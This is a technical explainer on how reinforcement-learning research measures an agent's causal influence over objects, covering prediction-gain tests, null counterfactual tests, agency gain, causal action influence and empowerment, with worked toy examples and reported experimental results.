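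The Chain of Interaction Skills therefore averages the gain only over steps that pass both thresholds. In the long row this gives 6.9 nats, however rarely the pushes occur. The selection also inflates the score, because only steps with a large gain can pass. Chuck and colleagues set ε_act to 2 and ε_pas to 0 (these are log densities, which can be positive), so every selected step has a gain above 2. They accepted a link between two objects only if the score exceeded 5.

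Rare contacts also make training harder, because a network can achieve a low average error while ignoring them. Chuck and colleagues gave extra weight to steps that the passive model predicted badly and on which the two objects were close together. Without the closeness condition, a large network might memorise the steps on which a block deflected the ball, and the detector would then attribute those deflections to the paddle. The condition is sensible, but it relies on knowledge of physics that a purely predictive test should not need.

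In the 2023 experiments, the detector without the closeness rule raised 2.4 false alarms per 1,000 steps of Breakout, more than the number of true bounces under random play, and missed 7 per cent of the bounces. With the rule, it raised 0.022 false alarms per 1,000 steps and missed 0.3 per cent of the bounces.

After the Chain of Interaction Skills algorithm had learned to steer the paddle, it found the link between paddle and ball in 80,000 further steps. Causal Dynamics Learning, a rival method that builds a single graph of general causal relations, also detected such links but needed more than 500,000 steps. Steering the paddle may have given the Chain of Interaction Skills better data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the detector.

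### Finding the relevant objects among many

The two-threshold rule considers one pair of factors at a time, but *Automated Discovery of Functional Actual Causes in Complex Environments* (Chuck, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) looks for all the factors that mattered at a given step. In its example, a pusher stands at position 49 on a line, with a block in front of it at 50 and an obstacle behind it at 20. The pusher moves two units and pushes the block to 52. Under standard definitions of actual causation, the obstacle's position is also a cause, and would be even if the obstacle were three million metres away, because the block would not have reached 52 if the obstacle had been in its way.

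This resembles the case of the neighbour who did not water the flowers, and a ranking of normality would exclude the distant obstacle. But nobody can write down a ranking for every state of a large, continuous world. Chuck and colleagues instead derive one from what is needed for prediction. They define an invariant preimage as a set of states within which some variables X determine the outcome on their own. If x is the value of X, c and c̃ are two settings of all the other variables, and u is the background noise, then

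f(x, c, u) = f(x, c̃, u)

whenever both states belong to the set. They divide all states among such sets and choose the division with the lowest total cost, Σ |Iₖ| · |bₖ|, where |Iₖ| is the number of states in a set and |bₖ| is the number of variables needed there. X = x is then a functional actual cause if it occurred, if another value of X would have changed the outcome, and if the observed state belongs to the set for X.

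In a small example with 12 states, a mover advances one cell unless an obstacle occupies the next cell. In ten states, the mover's position alone determines where it ends up, and only the other two also require the obstacle's position. Adding up the variables needed in each state gives 10 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 14, compared with 24 if both variables were used throughout. The obstacle therefore counts as a cause only when it blocks the mover.

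The division into sets, and therefore which outcome counts as normal, depends on how many states have each outcome. With the hand beside the box, two of the three actions leave the box still. The division that uses the fewest inputs predicts a motionless box from the box's position alone and needs the action only to predict the push, so a resting hand is not a cause. But if the hand also has the two duplicates of "right" from the earlier example, three of the five actions push the box. Treating the push as normal then uses 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7 inputs in total, while treating stillness as normal uses 2 × 1 + 3 × 2 = 8. Resting becomes a cause and pushing does not, as happened when the baseline was the most common outcome. Chuck and colleagues suggest weighting states by their probability, but leave this to future work.

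Searching every possible division is feasible only in tiny worlds. For larger ones, two networks can be trained together. One selects a few variables in each state, and the other predicts the outcome from those variables alone. Training minimises the number of selected variables plus a multiple of the prediction error, so a variable stays only if it reduces the error enough to outweigh the increase in that number. In the 2024 experiments, this method misidentified the causes in 3.6 per cent of cases in a small version of Breakout and 13 per cent in a pushing task, compared with 10 and 22 per cent for the best of three rival methods. Without careful tuning, however, the method could end up selecting no variables or all of them.

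### Removing an object

In 2025, Chuck and colleagues replaced this search with a single comparison in their null counterfactual test. They assume that every object i has a null state, in which it is absent. In state s, object i interacts with object j if

p(s′ⱼ | s) ≠ p(s′ⱼ | s with i absent)

If we remove the hand while it is pushing, the box no longer moves, so the two interact. They do not interact while the hand is resting, because the box stays where it is with or without the hand. The answer does not depend on how often the hand pushes or how many actions the designer lists.

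Overdetermination remains a problem. When a gust and the hand push the box together, removing either one changes nothing, so neither counts as interacting with the box. A more formal version of the definition also considers removing several objects at once, and would identify the hand and the gust jointly as the cause, but the algorithm removes objects only one at a time.

Nobody can observe the same step with and without an object, so a neural network has to predict both outcomes. It receives the state, the action and a mask, a table of zeros and ones that specifies which factors it may use to predict which. A zero stands for absence. Ideally, the training data come from episodes with different sets of objects, so that the network can learn how each object behaves when others are missing. The test then compares the log-likelihoods of what actually happened:

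log f(s′ⱼ | nothing removed) − log f(s′ⱼ | i removed) > ε

Chuck and colleagues set ε to 1, so the outcome must be at least 2.7 times as probable with the object as without it. Suppose the network gives a box on its own a 1 per cent chance of moving. The difference in log probability is then ln 100, or 4.6, for a push and ln(1/0.99), or 0.01, for a resting hand. The passive model gave ln 3 and ln 1.5 for the same two steps because it averaged over everything the hand usually does, whereas the masked network describes a row with no hand on it.

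The comparison fails if the network has seen few examples like the input with the cause removed. It may then give the actual outcome a low probability only because the input is unfamiliar, and the test detects an interaction that did not occur. To reduce these false alarms, Chuck and colleagues train a second network to predict the test's results. They use its predictions to hide objects at time steps where those objects seem to have no influence, then retrain the first network on this masked data so that it sees more combinations of missing objects. They repeat this process, but errors could reinforce themselves. If the second network misses a real push, the first learns to predict the movement without the hand, which makes the push harder to detect next time.

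In many tasks, every object is present in every episode, so Chuck and colleagues simulate absence with a passive model, which predicts an object's next state from its own present state. If the prediction is accurate, they assume that nothing is interacting with the object and randomly hide other objects from the network on that step. They used this method in all of their physical simulations. It can fail when an influence is steady. For example, a box on a shelf is perfectly predictable from its own position, so the network could learn that the box would stay in the air without the shelf.

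They compared the test with four other methods: functional actual causes; gradients, which measure how sensitive a prediction is to each input; the attention weights of a network; and neural contextual decomposition, which searches for states in which some inputs are irrelevant. The "random systems" in the table are artificial worlds in which one to six factors, called parents, can influence a target. The sprites are shapes that collide on a frictionless surface. The numbers are percentages of wrong answers.

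| Task | Null test, PointNet | Null test, graph network | Functional actual causes | Gradients | Attention | Contextual decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random system, one parent | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 4.5 | 4.8 | 30.3 |
| Random system, two parents | 1.4 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 22.1 |
| Random system, six parents | 25.1 | 26.3 | 27.3 | 40.2 | 35.4 | 31.1 |
| Two sprites | 4.5 | 6.2 | 15.3 | 13.7 | 28.6 | 25.3 |
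| Two sprites, rare contact | 6.5 | 6.9 | 15.5 | 14.0 | 30.2 | 23.2 |
| Six sprites | 7.4 | 8.3 | 30.6 | 24.0 | 18.4 | 16.0 |
| Air hockey | 11.3 | 13.9 | 16.9 | 47.5 | 39.8 | 14.3 |
| Robot pushing | 5.1 | 7.2 | 6.2 | 40.9 | 43.7 | 49.5 |
| Robot in a kitchen | 7.2 | 10.0 | 19.7 | 34.6 | 21.8 | 39.2 |

Half of the test cases were interactions, so a detector that always gave the same answer would be wrong 50 per cent of the time. The null test has the lowest error in every row, but with six parents its error is still 25.1 ± 5.8 per cent, against 27.3 ± 4.7 for functional actual causes, a difference well within the margin of error. The errors with six parents may be partly because these systems average the contributions of all the parents, so removing one changes the outcome only slightly and a fixed threshold can easily miss the change.

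In the physical tasks, the correct answer was whether the simulator registered contact. This is convenient but differs slightly from the definition, since two objects can touch without noticeably changing each other's motion.

### Tracing influence from an action to a distant object

An agent often affects an object only through other objects. Suppose the hand pushes the box into a second box, which then moves. The action affected the hand, the hand affected the first box, and the first box affected the second, but a single comparison between the action and the second box at the moment of the push would not show this.

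Chuck and colleagues trace such influence through a graph that contains every factor at every time step. An arrow joins two factors wherever the null test finds an interaction, and each factor also has an arrow to itself at the next step. If a path leads from an action to the target, the agent has exerted some control over it.

Hindsight filtering uses these paths to improve hindsight relabelling, a training technique for agents that must reach a given goal. When the agent fails, relabelling treats whatever it did achieve as the goal, so that the agent can still learn from the attempt. But a robot that never touches a block then gets full credit for leaving the block where it was. In air hockey, the agent would get credit for letting the puck fall past its paddle. Hindsight filtering discards episodes in which no path leads from an action to the target. In the remaining episodes, it chooses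 the substitute goal from the steps after the action's influence reached the target.

In 2025 experiments on simulated pushing, collision and air hockey tasks, filtering matched or outperformed the other training methods, and in the best case the agent needed a quarter as much experience. Interactions inferred by the null test worked about as well as true contacts, and sometimes better. Chuck and colleagues suspect that the test helps by ignoring contacts that hardly move the target.

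A path is a crude measure, though. One false arrow anywhere along it can connect an action to an object that the agent never influenced. This error is most likely in crowded scenes, and the tasks with obstacles used a simpler rule. That rule checks only whether the object that the agent moves directly has interacted with the target. The arrows from each factor to itself also never expire. Once the hand has nudged the box, every later position of the box counts as under the agent's control, even if the wind has since carried it across the row.

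### Agency gain

Ye (2026), in *From Prediction to Self*, applies the comparison to an agent's own actions. A small recurrent network predicts a signal with four channels, each a mixture of two sine waves and some noise. The agent's action is a number, and twice that number is added to one of the channels. One predictor receives the action and the other does not. The agency gain is the difference between their squared errors:

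A = ‖o − ô_world‖² − ‖o − ô_self‖²

Here o is the next observation, ô_world is the prediction without the action, and ô_self is the prediction with it. For the box, the average error is 2/9 without the action (the same as for the normal branch of the Controlled Effect Network) and zero with it, so the agency gain is 2/9. For the ball, both errors are 1/4, so the gain is zero.

The gain measures how much knowing the action improves prediction, so it can miss an agent's control when its actions barely vary. If the hand always goes right and pushes the box at every step, both predictors forecast the push and the gain is zero, although the hand causes every movement. Ye met this problem when training a policy to maximise agency gain directly. The policy settled on an almost constant action, and the predictor with the action did no better than the one without it. Another policy chose, from four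 candidate actions, the one for which the predictions differed most. Its actions stayed varied, and knowing them reduced the error by an average of 84 per cent over five runs.

Ye also compared a causal group, in which the network's internal state determined the action, with a control group, in which random noise with the same mean, variance and autocorrelation replaced the action. After Ye disconnected the actions from the signal for 2,000 steps, the causal group recovered to 74.8 per cent of its earlier accuracy and the control group to 57.2 per cent. In a related experiment, Ye trained both groups to represent whether they were currently acting and then removed the training signal. The causal group still did so with 94.9 per cent accuracy, while the control group's accuracy fell to 53.9 per cent, close to chance.

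Because the noise was matched to the actions, differences in action statistics alone cannot explain why the groups differ. But the control condition mainly breaks the link from the network's state to its action, whereas a test of causal control would need to break the link from the action to the signal. In the disconnection experiment, removing the noise disturbed the control group's predictions, so the noise had evidently affected the signal too. The results therefore concern the benefit of generating one's own actions more than the difference between having influence and lacking it.

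A further test replaces the predictor's action input with zero while the real action continues to affect the signal. Ye divides the resulting error by the normal error. After training, the ratio was 17.32, so the predictor clearly relied on the action. With the untrained policy it was 0.95, even though knowing the action had reduced the error by 98.8 per cent during the earlier phase of random actions. Ye first interprets the low ratio as the absence of a working causal loop, but then gives a simpler explanation. The predictor had already learned the action's effect, but the untrained policy produced actions so close to zero that replacing them with zero made no difference. The ratio can also be misleadingly high. It was 141.5 for one policy with a constant action, because the predictor had come to depend on that constant, although knowing the action gave it almost no advantage.

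### Good predictors that are not causes

The main objection to all of these tests is that a factor can help predict an outcome without influencing it. Under the lamp policy, for example, the hand goes right whenever a flash signals that the ball will move. Knowing the hand's action then improves the prediction of the ball by ln 2 at every step.

Chuck and colleagues accept in their 2023 paper that Granger's test does not demonstrate causality. They argue that their version amounts to a causal test if the state is fully observable and two further conditions hold. First, the suspected cause must vary independently of the target's state. They try to ensure this by choosing the paddle's goals at random, which would also break the link between the lamp and the hand. Second, every true cause must be at least as informative as the suspected one. Suppose a second paddle follows the first and actually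 hits the ball, but the agent has only a noisy reading of its position. The first paddle's position may then predict the bounce better, and the algorithm would select the first paddle. Random movement does not prevent this error, because both paddles move together. The error is less serious for measuring control, however, because moving the first paddle does move the second, which hits the ball.

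Functional actual causes exclude superfluous variables, but this does not help when two variables carry the same information. The lamp and the hand predict the ball equally well, and including either one adds the same penalty, so the training objective does not favor either one.

The null test has an advantage if the data include episodes without the hand. In those episodes the network must learn to predict the ball from the lamp, so removing the hand doesn't change its prediction. If the lamp is hidden from the network, the problem returns. The network then predicts the ball perfectly when the hand is present, but gives each outcome a probability of 1/2 when the hand is removed. The difference in log probability is ln 2, or 0.69, which happens to be below the threshold of 1. But if the ball moved only one step in ten, the difference on those steps would be ln 10, or 2.3, and the test would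 wrongly report an interaction.

Ye acknowledges that agency gain is an observational measure and relies on disconnecting the action input for causal evidence. This is a real intervention, but on the predictor rather than the world. Under the lamp policy, a predictor that receives the hand's action makes no errors about the ball. If we replace that input with "stay", it always predicts that the ball will stay still and is wrong half the time. The error would rise in the same way if the hand did control the ball. Holding the hand still after a flash would show that it doesn't, because the ball would roll anyway.

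## Measuring how far an outcome depends on the action in one situation

We apply the tests so far after a step, to determine whether the hand made a difference to it. Seitzer and colleagues propose a test that we can apply before the hand moves, to determine whether the box's next cell depends on what the hand does from the current position. This is a test of potential control, and its result applies to the situation rather than to any single action.

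They had practical reasons for not measuring the effect of a single action. To work out a normal outcome, an agent would have to know how everything else in its world usually behaves, and for some agents every available action affects the world. Asking only whether another action would have led to a different outcome avoids both problems.

### Local causal graphs

A causal graph has an arrow from each variable to every variable that it directly affects. In the running example, an arrow runs from the action to the box's next position because the hand can push the box from some positions, although on a long row the hand is usually too far away. A graph that has to hold in every state has many such arrows. Seitzer and colleagues draw arrows from the action and every part of the present state to every part of the next state.

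A local causal graph describes a single state. To build it, we fix the present state s and delete arrows until each one left is needed. An arrow is needed if the variable it points to still depends on the variable it comes from once we know all the other influences. The arrow from the action to the box stays when the hand is beside the box, but we delete it when the hand is two cells away. The action has no arrow to the ball in any state.

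Seitzer and colleagues prove that the arrow from the action to an object's next state exists exactly when the two are statistically dependent given the present state s. If they are dependent, some path in the graph must connect them. That path can't run through the present state, which we hold fixed, and the model has no effects between objects within a single step, so the path must be the direct arrow. Conversely, if the arrow remains after the deletions, the two must be dependent, because otherwise we would have deleted it.

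The remaining factor is the policy, since statistical dependence could vary with how often the agent takes each action. But the probability P(x | s, a) that the object ends up in state x is the same under every policy, because the policy does not change what an action does.

Suppose first that the object's next state depends on the action under some policy. Then that policy sometimes takes two actions, a₁ and a₂, for which some outcome x has different probabilities:

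P(x | s, a₁) ≠ P(x | s, a₂)

Any policy with full support also takes both actions sometimes, so the same dependence exists under that policy.

If the outcome does not depend on the action under one policy with full support, then P(x | s, a) is the same for every available action, so the outcome does not depend on the action under any other policy either.

Showing that the agent has control is therefore easier than showing that it has none. Any policy that reveals a dependence shows control, but ruling control out requires a policy with full support, one that gives every action a nonzero probability. If the hand only ever stayed still or moved left, its movements would never show that it could push the box.

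This test's result is more stable than the earlier tests' results, which could reverse if the hand had duplicates of the action "right" or went right nine times in ten. Neither change affects whether the box's next position depends on the action.

### Causal action influence

Mutual information is zero exactly when two variables are independent, so Seitzer and colleagues use it to measure control. Causal action influence is the mutual information between the action and an object's next state, given the present state s. By definition, this is the divergence of the joint distribution of the two from the distribution they would have if they were independent:

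C(s) = Σₐ Σₓ P(a, x | s) log [P(a, x | s) / (π(a | s) P(x | s))]

Here π is the policy, and P(x | s) is the probability of x for someone who does not know which action the agent will take. Since P(a, x | s) = π(a | s) P(x | s, a), the policy cancels inside the logarithm:

C(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) Σₓ P(x | s, a) log [P(x | s, a) / P(x | s)]

The inner sum is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, so causal action influence is the average divergence between the outcome of a known action and the outcome of an unknown one:

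C(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) · D(P(x | s, a) ‖ P(x | s))

When the hand is beside the box, the divergence is ln 3 for going right and ln 1.5 for each of the other two actions, so the average is 0.637 nats.

| Object and situation | Chance of moving: right | Stay | Left | Action unknown | Causal action influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box, hand beside it | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 0.637 nats |
| Box, hand two cells away | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
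| Ball | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

The passive and active models gave the same figure of 0.637 for the box because causal action influence is also the average gain in log-likelihood from knowing the action. In the formula, log P(x | s, a) is the log-likelihood that a perfect predictor gives to the outcome based on the state and the action, and log P(x | s) is the log-likelihood based on the state alone. Causal action influence averages the difference over the possible actions and outcomes in a single state, whereas the earlier score averaged it over a whole record. On the long row, where the hand pushed the box only once in 1,000 steps, the earlier score fell to 0.008 nats, but causal action influence is still 0.637 nats whenever the hand is beside the box.

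The policy can change this number, though not whether it is zero. With the two duplicates of "right", the figure is 0.673 nats. If the hand goes right 99 times in 100, it falls to 0.056 nats. Seitzer and colleagues therefore always calculate it for a policy that chooses uniformly among the actions, whatever policy produced the data. (The maximum over all policies is the one-step form of empowerment.)

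Prediction errors can make the measured gain too large as well as too small. Suppose a badly trained passive model gives the box a probability of only 1/10 of moving. The measured gain is then (1/3) ln 10 + (2/3) ln (1/0.9), or 0.838 nats, which is more than the action can contribute. In *Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization*, Bateman, Yin and colleagues (2026) avoid this overestimate by taking both predictions from one model, averaging its predictions over the actions to get the prediction without the action. They prove that, averaged over states, the gain on real outcomes then cannot exceed the true mutual information. The shortfall is a divergence between the true probabilities of the actions given the outcome and those the model infers, so it cannot be negative.

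This bound helps explain a common fault in the models Bateman and colleagues study, which simulate a robot's future. Expert demonstrators take nearly the same action each time they are in a given state, like the hand that goes right 99 times in 100. A model trained on their data can predict well while ignoring the action, and it then shows the robot succeeding whatever the robot does. In Four Rooms, a small navigation task where every state and action can be checked, the gain had a correlation of 0.979 with how faithfully the models simulated the environment. This correlation is partly due to how the measures are defined, because both increase when a model correctly predicts the result of each action.

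### Estimating the measure from experience

A robot's position varies continuously, so the robot is almost never in exactly the same state twice and cannot count outcomes. Seitzer and colleagues instead train a neural network on recorded steps. Given a state and an action, the network outputs the mean and variance of a Gaussian distribution for the object's next position. Training maximises the likelihood of the recorded next positions.

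To score a state, they draw K = 64 actions at random and ask the network for a prediction for each. The average of the 64 Gaussians, called a mixture, stands in for the outcome when the action is unknown. The score is the average divergence of the individual predictions from this mixture:

Ĉ(s) = (1/K) Σᵢ D(p(x | s, aᵢ) ‖ (1/K) Σₖ p(x | s, aₖ))

The divergence of a Gaussian from a mixture has no exact formula, so the score uses the midpoint between a lower and an upper bound, with negative results set to zero. If the score is above a threshold, the agent counts as in control. With a correct network, the estimate approaches the true value from below as K grows, but it never exceeds ln K.

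The Gaussian assumption can give the correct score even when the true distribution is not Gaussian. The ball either stays or moves one cell, but a well-trained network would predict a mean of 1/2 and a standard deviation of 1/2 for every action. All 64 predictions would be identical, so the score would correctly be zero. However, the estimator would miss an action that changed the shape of the distribution without changing its mean or variance.

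The network's training data also needs to include the kinds of action that the estimator samples. Seitzer and colleagues mostly used data from agents that were learning a task, whose actions were not uniformly random. Training only on steps with randomly chosen actions could have reduced the resulting bias, but the network performed better when trained on all the data.

### How well it detects control

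The 2021 experiments used two simulated tasks. In 1DSlide, the agent and an object are on a line, and the agent has to hit the object hard enough to slide it into a target zone that the agent cannot enter. In FetchPickAndPlace, a robot arm picks up an object and moves it to a goal.

Testing a detector of potential control requires knowing what the agent could have done. For 1DSlide, Seitzer and colleagues simulated full acceleration in both directions and checked whether either would change the object's state. For the arm, they recorded how far it could move in one step from 133,000 starting positions. They labelled the agent as in control if the object was within that range or if the arm touched it in the next step. By this rule, the agent was in control in 45.3 per cent of the test states.

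They compared causal action influence with three other scores: the entropy of the object's next position, the attention a Transformer network paid to the action when predicting the object, and whether the simulator registered contact. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a score ranks a random state with control above a random state without it, so guessing gives 0.5. Average precision is the share of flagged states in which the agent has control, averaged over thresholds. F1 is reported at the threshold that maximizes it.

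| Score | 1DSlide: AUC | Average precision | F1 | FetchPickAndPlace: AUC | Average precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal action influence | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| Entropy | 0.96 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Attention | 0.42 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| Contact | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.73 |

Attention did no better than chance. Its F1 of 0.62 on the arm task is the same as a detector would get by flagging every state. Contact did worse than causal action influence, largely because it shows when the arm touches the object, while the labels also include states in which the arm could have touched it but did not. Chuck and colleagues treated contact as the correct answer when they tested their null comparison, so their error rates can't be compared with these. They included causal action influence in their training experiments,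 but not in their comparison of detectors.

The entropy score failed because uncertainty about an object is different from influence over it. Seitzer and colleagues define this baseline in two ways. In the main text, it is the uncertainty about the object's next position given the state, which is 0.637 nats for the box and 0.693 for the ball. By this measure, the hand would seem to have more control over the ball. In the appendix, it is the average uncertainty that remains once the action is known, which is 0 for the box and still 0.693 for the ball. Causal action influence subtracts the second quantity from the first, leaving the uncertainty that knowing the action removes. Entropy probably did as well as it did because objects in these two tasks seldom move unless the agent moves them, so most of the uncertainty arises when the agent is near.

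The average precision of causal action influence fell gradually as Seitzer and colleagues added more sensor noise to the arm task, using random errors scaled to each measurement's normal variation. Detection was also harder on data from an arm moving at random, which had control in only 3.3 per cent of states and never lifted the object. In one episode where the arm briefly touched the object, the score rose around the contact but stayed low for several steps while the arm hovered nearby, although the object was labelled as within reach. Seitzer and colleagues attribute such misses to the network, but note that the labels are approximate.

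A third task, FetchRotTable, is closer to the ball example. The object rests on a table that turns by 45 degrees over 25 steps and then pauses for five, so the object often moves without the arm's help. Here Seitzer and colleagues measured how quickly an agent learned when it trained more often on episodes with a high total influence, rather than how well the score detected influence. Across this task and two others, the agent reached a 60 per cent success rate 1.5 to 2.5 times as fast as with prioritised experience replay, a standard method that favours steps on which the agent's estimate of future reward was most wrong. This is indirect evidence that the score can ignore the table's movement. However, the state included the table's angle, its speed and how far it was about to turn, which made the object's movement with the table predictable. A detection test with an object that moves unpredictably,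 like the ball with its coin toss, would have separated influence from entropy more clearly.

### Whether this action caused this outcome

With the hand beside the box, causal action influence is 0.637 nats whether the hand then pushes the box, rests or moves away. If the box moves, the score shows only that the hand could have caused the movement. Seitzer and colleagues reply that their applications need to find the situations in which an agent has influence. That reply does not cover credit assignment, which they suggest as a future use.

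The separate terms of the average do not give the answer either. *Reducing Action Space for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Causal Effect Estimation* (2025) scores an action by how far its outcome diverges from the average outcome. In the example, going right scores 1.099 nats, but even resting scores 0.405. An action can also score zero when the agent has control. Suppose one action always moves the box, another never does, and a third moves it half the time. The third matches the average exactly, so it scores zero.

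Yang, Sun and Zhao (2026) prove in *WhatIf* that changing the formula does not solve the problem, because two worlds can give each action the same distribution of outcomes and still differ in what switching actions would change on a single occasion. The honest ball and the rigged ball differ in this way.

Causal action influence is zero for both balls, and neither local graph has an arrow from the action. The average effect is also zero, so someone who relied on it would predict the same outcome under the other action. That prediction would always be right for the honest ball and always wrong for the rigged one. Yang and colleagues show that the expected squared error of such a prediction equals the variance of the individual effect, which is 0 for the honest ball and 1 for the rigged one.

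*WhatIf* proposes a model that infers the hidden circumstances of a step, such as an object's friction, and then predicts the outcome of every alternative action under those same circumstances. Because the data do not determine these predictions, they depend on the structure the designer gives the model. The paper describes experiments to test this approach, using a simulator that can repeat a step with the same random numbers, but does not report results.

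This difficulty does not arise when the state and the action together determine the outcome, as they do for the box. An accurate model then gives the result of every action, so we can compare the action taken with any baseline.

### Limitations and later tests

Seitzer and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate needs an accurate model and that deep networks sometimes fail to learn how actions affect objects. The estimator compares the network's predictions only with one another, so if the network wrongly predicts that going right moves the ball, the ball gets a positive score. In 2024, *Causal Action Influence Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation* used the measure to find objects outside the agent's control, and created new training examples by swapping those objects between recorded steps. It did not recheck the agent's influence in the new combinations, because the learned measure is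 prone to error on unfamiliar inputs.

Later work with a walking robot had the same limitation. *CAIMAN* (Yuan, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) trained a four-legged robot to push a box to a target, with a bonus for reaching states in which it had more influence over the box. In a recorded episode, the influence score rose when the robot touched the box. But training went poorly, even without obstacles, when a network had to learn the box's motion from scratch. The successful version started with a simple rule that the box moves only if the robot is close and heading towards it, and trained a network to correct the rule's errors. This version also worked in rooms with walls, and the trained robot pushed a real box while a motion-capture system tracked their positions. Because the rule already specifies roughly where the robot has influence, these results support the measure more as a training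 signal than as a way to discover influence.

Yuan and colleagues also changed the estimator to sample only velocities close to the walking robot's current one, because the robot cannot reach every speed within one step. Including unreachable velocities could have overstated the robot's influence.

The measure also assumes that the agent observes the full state, so that nothing hidden affects both the action and the outcome. Yang and colleagues show that a weaker condition is enough to learn the effects of actions, namely that the record contains everything the policy uses to choose them. An object's weight can stay hidden as long as the policy does not respond to it in some unrecorded way. Leaving the lamp out of the record breaks this condition, and a network trained on that record would learn that going right moves the ball. Recording the lamp is not enough, because the policy still lacks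 full support in the states that matter. The hand always goes right after a flash, so the data contain no example of what happens if it stays.

Someone still has to supply the factors. Even with the right factors, the 2021 measure covers only the direct effect of an action on an object, and Seitzer and colleagues left influence between objects for future work. *Learning Interactive World Model for Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends the measure to pairs of objects by comparing predictions of one object's next state with and without the other object's current state. This could detect the first box pushing the second. But the argument from full support does not automatically apply to pairs of objects, because an agent that can choose its actions at random still cannot put the first box wherever it likes.

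## Empowerment as a measure of potential control

Causal action influence changes with the policy, so Seitzer and colleagues calculated it for an agent that chooses uniformly among its actions. Empowerment uses whichever policy gives the highest value. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced it in 2005 as the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to its later sensor states. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, set out the theory. For one step from a state s, the definition is

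E(s) = max I(A; Y | s)

Here A is the action, Y is the agent's sensor reading one step later, and the maximum runs over all probability distributions on the available actions.

The word "channel" comes from communication engineering. On a noisy telephone line, each signal sent can arrive as one of several signals, and the line's capacity is the highest rate at which a sender can reliably transmit information. In empowerment, the actions are the signals sent, the sensor readings are the signals received, and the world is the line between them.

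Suppose the sensors show only the box and the hand is beside it. If the hand goes right half the time, the box is equally likely to move or stay, and knowing the action removes all of that uncertainty. The mutual information is then 1 bit, compared with 0.918 bits (0.637 nats) when the three actions are equally likely. Because the box has only two possible outcomes, 1 bit is the maximum for any policy, and is therefore the hand's one-step empowerment over the box. That empowerment is zero when the hand is two cells away, and the hand's empowerment over the ball is always zero.

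When each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable results. Klyubin and colleagues' first example was a maze in which an agent could move in four directions or stay put. Five steps allow 5⁵ = 3,125 action sequences, but on an open floor these reach only 61 different cells, so empowerment is at most log₂ 61, or 5.93 bits, and it is lower where walls put some of those cells out of reach.

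### What an agent could do, and what it could notice

The policy that achieves the maximum is used only to measure the channel, and the agent need not follow it. A hand that rests beside the box forever still has one bit of empowerment over it. Empowerment thus measures potential control, as its inventors intended. Salge and colleagues begin by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew. Most people would say yes even if they have no bottle to open, because the corkscrew gives them another option. Money in a bank account, social status among chimpanzees and sugar around a bacterium are valuable in a similar way, and empowerment measures them all on one scale.

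The probabilities in the formula have to describe interventions. Frequencies recorded under the lamp policy would wrongly give the hand one bit of empowerment over the ball. Salge and colleagues allow observed frequencies only if nothing else affects both the actions and the readings, and the readings do not affect the actions.

Empowerment also requires the agent to perceive its effects. If the hand's sensors did not register the box, its empowerment over the box would be zero however often it pushed. Partial perception gives a value in between. Suppose the sensors show only the sum of the box's and the ball's positions. After a push the sum rises by 1 or 2, and after any other action it rises by 0 or 1. A rise of 2 means the hand pushed, and a rise of 0 means it did not. A rise of 1 is ambiguous and occurs half the time whatever the hand does, so the empowerment is half a bit.

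Control theory treats controllability, the ability to influence a system, separately from observability, the ability to infer its state from measurements. Klyubin and colleagues combined them because they wanted a measure that an organism could use from its own point of view, and an organism cannot reliably use effects that it never perceives. Their other reason was evolutionary. Limbs with imperceptible effects and sensors that detect nothing relevant are a waste, so natural selection should remove them, as it has reduced the eyes of fish that live in the dark.

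An outside observer who only wants to know whether the hand controls the box may not care what the hand's sensor detects. The observer can then use the box's true position instead of the sensor reading, as the remaining calculations for the box do.

### Finding the maximum

The Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, published in 1972, finds the best distribution when the probabilities P(y | a) are known. It repeats a few simple steps:

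1. Start with equal probabilities p(a) for all actions.
2. For each action, calculate the divergence of its outcome from the average outcome, d(a) = Σ P(y | a) ln [P(y | a) / P(y)].
3. Multiply each p(a) by e^d(a), then divide all the results by their sum so that they again add up to 1.
4. Recalculate the divergences and estimate the capacity as Σ p(a) d(a). Stop if it has hardly changed, and otherwise return to step 3.

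An action whose outcome stands out from the average becomes more probable, which makes its outcome less unusual in the next round. At the maximum, every action that the policy uses has the same divergence. For the hand beside the box, one round is enough:

| | Right | Stay | Left | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | |
| Divergence | ln 3 | ln 1.5 | ln 1.5 | 0.637 nats |
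| Probability × e^divergence | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | |
| New probability | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | |
| New divergence | ln 2 | ln 2 | ln 2 | 0.693 nats = 1 bit |

The calculation takes longer when outcomes are random. If a weak push moves the box only nine times in ten, the probability of going right rises from 1/3 to 0.436 in the first round and 0.453 in the second, then settles at 0.456. Empowerment falls to 0.763 bits. The starting distribution must again have full support, meaning that every action has a positive probability, because each update multiplies the previous probability and an action that starts at zero stays at zero.

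### Looking several steps ahead

If we now put one empty cell between the hand and the box, no single action can move the box, so one-step empowerment over it is zero. The n-step form of empowerment treats each sequence of n actions as one action and uses the reading after the last of them. Of the nine two-step sequences here, only "right, right" pushes the box. Two outcomes are again possible, so two-step empowerment is one bit.

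A uniform choice among the nine sequences would give only

(1/9) ln 9 + (8/9) ln (9/8) = 0.349 nats,

or about half a bit. The Blahut-Arimoto algorithm raises the probability of "right, right" from 1/9 to 1/2 and reduces each of the others to 1/16. The table gives empowerment over the box in bits for different distances and horizons, where the horizon is the number of steps considered.

| Empty cells between hand and box | One step | Two steps | Three steps |
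|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.585 | 2 |
| One | 0 | 1 | 1.585 |
| Two | 0 | 0 | 1 |

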